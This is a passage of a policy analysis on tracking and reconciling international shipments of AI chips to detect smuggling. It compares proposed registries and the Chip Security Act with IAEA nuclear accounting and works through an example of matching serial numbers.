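Since 2025, Malaysia has required permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Tom's Hardware reports that Singapore and Taiwan have similar controls. These permits record onward shipments, the stage at which most of the known diversions happened, but they omit servers that smugglers declare as electrical components to avoid applying for a permit.

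Malaysia's government also appears to lack a complete list of who bought the chips. On 30 November its trade minister asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them so the authorities could monitor the chips' use. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting the chips. That admission is hard to reconcile with the permit requirement, unless the government considers its existing powers too weak.

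### What chipmakers object to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the act who worked on the technical questions with Nvidia, disagrees. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalls Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

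Nvidia's own actions are better evidence of whether chips can be tracked. On 30 November it announced that customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking these customers' chips is technically impossible. The association's doubts remain reasonable for chips whose owners disconnect them or interfere with the software, although a chip that stops reporting would give an auditor a reason to visit.

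Nvidia also argues that existing controls work. After the Janford arrests, a spokesman said the company rigorously tracked transactions, including second-hand sales of older chips, and that building a data centre from smuggled GPUs was extremely difficult. Nvidia refuses to repair or support diverted systems, which probably makes smuggled chips less useful. But the Shanghai rack was in a data centre, and Gigabyte learned where it was only after someone else had found it. Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the bill, replies that diversion remains a problem even if companies didn't know about it.

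Rehman, by contrast, objects that the bill is too weak, because a company that knows when its periodic inspection is due can prepare for it. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged use of fake equipment in the Supermicro case supports this objection. The committee's text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, so even if the bill became law in December 2026, chips might not need such a check until December 2027.

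## A scheme for reconciling declared AI chip shipments

States would have to agree to report AI chip shipments before the records could be compared as the IAEA compares nuclear ones. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, and nearly all include a register of chips.

### Who would declare what

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a directory of chip owners. Inspectors would monitor production at the few factories that make advanced chips. A chain of custody would then trace each chip to its final owner, and the directory would list the owner's name with the chip's identifier.

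Later proposals differ mainly in who has to report. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) want data centre operators to register their chips and locations with a central regulator, with the entry updated at each sale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have producers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a registry, starting among allied countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would start registration at the factory and log later owners, declared uses and transfers in a database. Customs officers would check shipments against the database and seize undeclared chips.

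*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the most detailed text, a draft treaty. The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical body. Within 120 days, each government would give this body a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, including locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

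Governments would also have to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for the technical body's approval. For international transfers, the sending and receiving governments would both coordinate with the body on the route, custody and receipt. This closely resembles the two-sided notice that the UN Security Council required for Iraq. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

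National registers would need less agreement. In 2025 CNAS proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which Bruna Avellar co-wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Such a register would help the United States enforce its own rules, but it would not include reports from foreign governments to compare with the seller's.

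*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals, including several of those above. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade. This is a weakness, because most of the known diversions happened after a legal sale. If only the seller reports to the register, the regulator can't tell whether the chips arrived.

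### Two reports on every chip

An agreement could require the exporting and importing governments to report separately to a new chip agency. Their reports would need roughly these fields:

| Field | Exporting state | Importing state |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer number | Issued by the agency before dispatch | The same number |
| Companies | Maker, seller, buyer and data centre operator | Buyer and data centre operator |
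| Goods | Model and number of chips sent | Model and number of chips counted on arrival |
| Identity | Serial numbers of the chips or boards, and of the server that holds them | The same numbers, scanned from the goods |
| Date | Day of dispatch | Day of arrival |
| Place | Route, carrier and address of intended use | Address where the chips are now |
| Correction | Number of the report it replaces, if any | Number of the report it replaces, if any |

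The link between chip and server keeps the agency from counting a chip twice if it travels first on a board and later inside a server.

The agency would give the importing government the transfer number but not the exporter's list of serial numbers. Unlike an importer under Annex II, the buyer could not copy the agency's figures, so its staff would have to read the serial numbers from the machines. A dishonest buyer could still copy them from the seller's packing list, so inspectors would have to visit some randomly chosen sites.

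The reporting threshold should apply to the performance of a single chip, not the size of a shipment. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to chips in one place. If a buyer gets one eight-chip H100 server from each of three sellers and puts them in one building, no sale reaches the limit, but the building holds 24 chips. Annex II has the same problem with graphite. Setting the threshold above the performance of gaming cards would keep most consumer products out of the system, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

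Deadlines can be short because a handheld scanner can produce most of the report. The exporting government might give notice 14 days before dispatch, as in the draft treaty, and confirm the dispatch within two working days. The importing government might report within 14 days of arrival. If it had not reported the arrival 45 days after dispatch, the agency would question both governments and give them 14 days to answer. The agency would have an answer, or a refusal, within 59 days of dispatch. Under Annex II, the exporter's first report can take five months.

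### Matching by serial number, batch and hand

The agency's software would first search for each serial number on the exporter's list in all states' receipts, not just the declared destination's, so it would also find chips that had gone elsewhere. It would then flag duplicates within the export reports or within the receipts. A number repeated in one exporter's report is probably a clerical mistake, but receipts for the same number in two countries could mean that smugglers had copied a label.

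Some receipts will lack chip numbers, for example because a data centre scanned only the outside of its servers. The software would then compare batches, such as the chips in one server, by transfer number, server number, model and quantity. A batch match is weaker evidence because it shows that a server with the right number arrived, but not that the original eight chips were still inside.

Analysts would match the remaining entries by hand from shipping papers. The software should leave far fewer entries unmatched than the IAEA's does, because an honest data centre operator has no reason to renumber chips the way importers rename batches of uranium. Nobody has tried the software on real shipments between states.

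Suppose exporters record 10,000 chips sent to State B in one quarter, and State B declares 9,200. The difference of 800 is 8% of the total and looks alarming. The agency works through the entries as follows:

| Check | Entries explained | Entries still open |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters' list before any check | 0 | 10,000 |
| Serial numbers that exporters entered twice | 40 | 9,960 |
| State B's receipts, by serial number | 9,000 | 960 |
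| State B's receipts, by batch | 160 | 800 |
| State B's receipts, by hand | 40 | 760 |
| State C's receipts, by serial number | 180 | 580 |
| Carriers' records of goods in transit | 500 | 80 |

The 40 double entries could come from a seller and a freight agent who both reported the same five servers. Only 9,960 chips left the exporting countries. The 180 chips in State C are accounted for, but the exporters' reports give the wrong destination. If the sellers had permission to supply only State B, their governments may still have a case against them.

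The explanation that 500 chips are in transit is provisional. A buyer could easily claim this to gain time, so the agency should keep these entries open until a receipt arrives or the 45 days run out.

That leaves 80 chips, or ten eight-chip servers. If the missing chips were H100s, they would be worth about $2.5 million, based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. They would also be five times the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

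The agency now has the serial numbers of ten servers. It can ask the seller for signed delivery notes, the buyer for its records of incoming goods, and the manufacturer whether anyone has requested repairs or software support for these servers. Someone may have stolen them, or the seller may have forgotten to withdraw a report on a cancelled order. The servers may also be in a hidden data centre, but the gap alone doesn't make this more likely than the other explanations.

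Serial numbers would also expose a substitution. If the buyer in State B replaced the ten servers with ten from an undeclared source, the totals would still match, but the serial numbers would show that 80 declared chips were missing and 80 others had arrived without an exporter's report.

### Why customs totals would miss the ten servers

Customs statistics are too coarse to reveal the loss. At $31,250 each, the 9,960 chips that left the exporting countries were worth $311.25 million. Once the goods in transit arrive, the importing countries have 9,880 chips worth $308.75 million. The difference is $2.5 million, or 0.8%.

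If freight and insurance add 0.81% to the import values, the two totals agree exactly and don't reveal the missing servers. If they add 2%, the importers' total is about $3.7 million higher than the exporters', so the loss looks like a surplus. Until the late goods arrive, the 500 chips in transit create a separate gap of $15.6 million, more than six times the value of the missing servers.

Comparing quantities would help little, because one country's customs office may count servers while another's counts boards, and a small mistake in recording the ordinary computers that fall under the same codes could easily exceed ten servers. Customs officers would help more by checking the serial numbers in individual shipments, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest.

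### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Chips suit this method better than nuclear material in some respects. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory these chips need. An agency could therefore count chips before their first sale. If a packaging plant received 60,000 memory stacks and each processor needed six, the plant should have produced about 10,000 processors, allowing for scrap and unused stock. IAEA analysts apply the same reasoning to rotor tubes.

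Serial numbers are another advantage. Once a fuel factory blends two batches of uranium, nobody can separate them again, but chips remain separate items. Most makers of AI chips already issue serial numbers, as the forum post *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* points out.

The high price of AI chips makes detailed records affordable. If the reports on both sides cost $50 per chip in total, reporting 10,000 H100s would cost $500,000, or 0.16% of their value. Governments would be unlikely to require such records for ordinary computer parts, which are much cheaper.

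### Where it breaks down

A reactor vessel normally stays where its buyer installs it, but a server can change owners several times. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains that smugglers usually re-export chips from a country where a shell company or distributor has imported them legally. They relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. Every resale would need two more reports, and if one was missing, the company the agency needed to ask might no longer exist.

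The volume of civilian trade would also strain the system. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If five million chips crossed a border in a year and software matched 99% of them, analysts would have to trace the other 50,000. That is equivalent to 6,250 eight-chip servers, or about 25 servers every working day. At the IAEA's foreign match rate of 25%, they would have to trace 3.75 million chips.

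The existing stock is a separate problem because its owners bought it before any register existed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect these chips to be difficult, though inspectors could perhaps verify the locations and owners of many of them retroactively. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. Scher and colleagues would compare owners' first declarations with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years. This is sensible, but some sellers will have closed or lost their records.

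Even if the records for every shipment matched, the agency would not know who was using the chips, because an AI company can rent chips in another country over the internet. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, since the uranium and the centrifuges must be in the same place. Some Chinese companies rent chips abroad this way, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. To find out who was using the chips, the agency would need cloud companies to identify their customers and declare large computing jobs. The article says that a US bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

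The greatest difference is that no inspectors have a right to enter data centres. States take the IAEA's questions seriously because it may send inspectors. BIS is the nearest equivalent for American chips, but Avellar writes that in July 2026 it struggled to carry out even its existing checks because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar does not expect this to make up the shortfall. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists, and a sales contract would give auditors weaker rights than a treaty gives inspectors.

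The draft treaty offers a precedent for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan allows IAEA inspections under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

### What no matching can find

If neither side declares a sale, the agency has no declarations to match. The best additional check is counting chips at the factory. If manufacturers report five million finished chips in a year, and exporters, domestic buyers and warehouses together account for 4.99 million, the agency knows that 10,000 are missing, though not where they went.

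Searching directly for the hidden chips works only when many of them are in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because such sites need large and unusual cooling plants. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with no conspicuous cooling outside. The ten missing servers would take up even less space, so the agency would depend on whistleblowers and tips to find them.

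The agreement could also reduce the motive to hide sales. Under the draft treaty, sales between member states would normally get approval, so an honest buyer in China would no longer need a smuggler. Sales to countries outside the agreement would normally not get approval, so smugglers would look for customers there instead.

Matching also misses domestic production, such as China's, because a chip that stays in the country where it was made has no importer. Scher and Thiergart propose inspections of chip factories, including audits of their stocks. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds two checks on purchases. Inspectors would search known factories' orders for undeclared machines and materials, and search suppliers' sales for customers that might be secret factories. The second check is promising because only ASML makes the lithography machines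 for the most advanced chips. It is weaker for older equipment, which more companies make and many factories already own.

The third blind spot is a move after a matched receipt. Suppose State B declares its 9,200 chips correctly, and the buyer then moves 80 of them to another site. The records still match, so somebody has to check the chips again. If inspectors choose n chips at random from the register, their chance of finding at least one missing is approximately:

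chance = 1 − (1 − 80 ÷ 9,200)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion, they would have to look for about 340 chips. If the buyer had moved a tenth of the chips, looking for 29 would be enough. Random checks are therefore good at finding large diversions, but finding small ones requires checking many more chips.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes an alternative in which BIS selects serial numbers at random and the owners must quickly send in those chips. It describes the expected burden as small. This is believable for 29 chips but less so for 340, which would probably come from about 300 different servers.

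A cheaper check measures how quickly a chip answers a signal. A trusted server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, according to Transformer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that close to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in China. But the proof relies on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make another chip answer in its place.

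Avellar points out that this method reveals little while chips are in transport or storage, which is when matching is most useful. So matching and this method would complement each other. But the necessary software is not yet widespread. Nvidia's tracking tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips.

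### Confidentiality and cost

A complete register would contain valuable secrets. A cloud company could use it to learn how much computing power its rivals were about to install. Governments have a more serious worry, which is that the register could serve as a list of military targets. According to Scher and colleagues, one advantage of concentrating chips in known places is that other states could disable them if a government broke the agreement.

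Tracking software also raises security objections. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denies this and has campaigned against building back doors or kill switches into its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the US bill, says that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. Security specialists cited by TRT World believe that location checks need not expose customers' data. These answers are technically reasonable, but they won't reassure a government that distrusts whoever writes the software.

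Shipment reports avoid this problem because they need no software in the chip. An agency could also protect the data by receiving serial numbers only in coded form. The two governments would encode them with a shared secret key, and the agency would check whether the codes matched without learning the numbers. But one mistyped digit would produce a completely different code, so the agency could not recognise a near match. It would have to ask for the original numbers whenever two codes didn't match, even for clerical mistakes that are easy to resolve today.

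Critics of tracking also question whether it is worth the money. The Standard notes that the Chip Security Act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company called the diversion found so far insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. But it also cites a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research institute, which found that signal-based location checks were the cheapest available option.

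Cheaper checks can also provide weaker evidence. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let a company headquartered in the United States periodically certify that all its chips were accounted for, if the Commerce Department was satisfied that the company securely controlled them. This would cost much less than an inspection, but the government would again have only the owner's account.

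Whether the expense is justified depends on the agreement's purpose. Eighty chips hardly matter if the aim is to slow a country that has more than a million, but they matter a great deal if states have agreed that nobody may run more than 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a prohibited training run would need only a ninth as much computing capacity after two years, so the agency would have to find ever smaller gaps in the records to give the same assurance.
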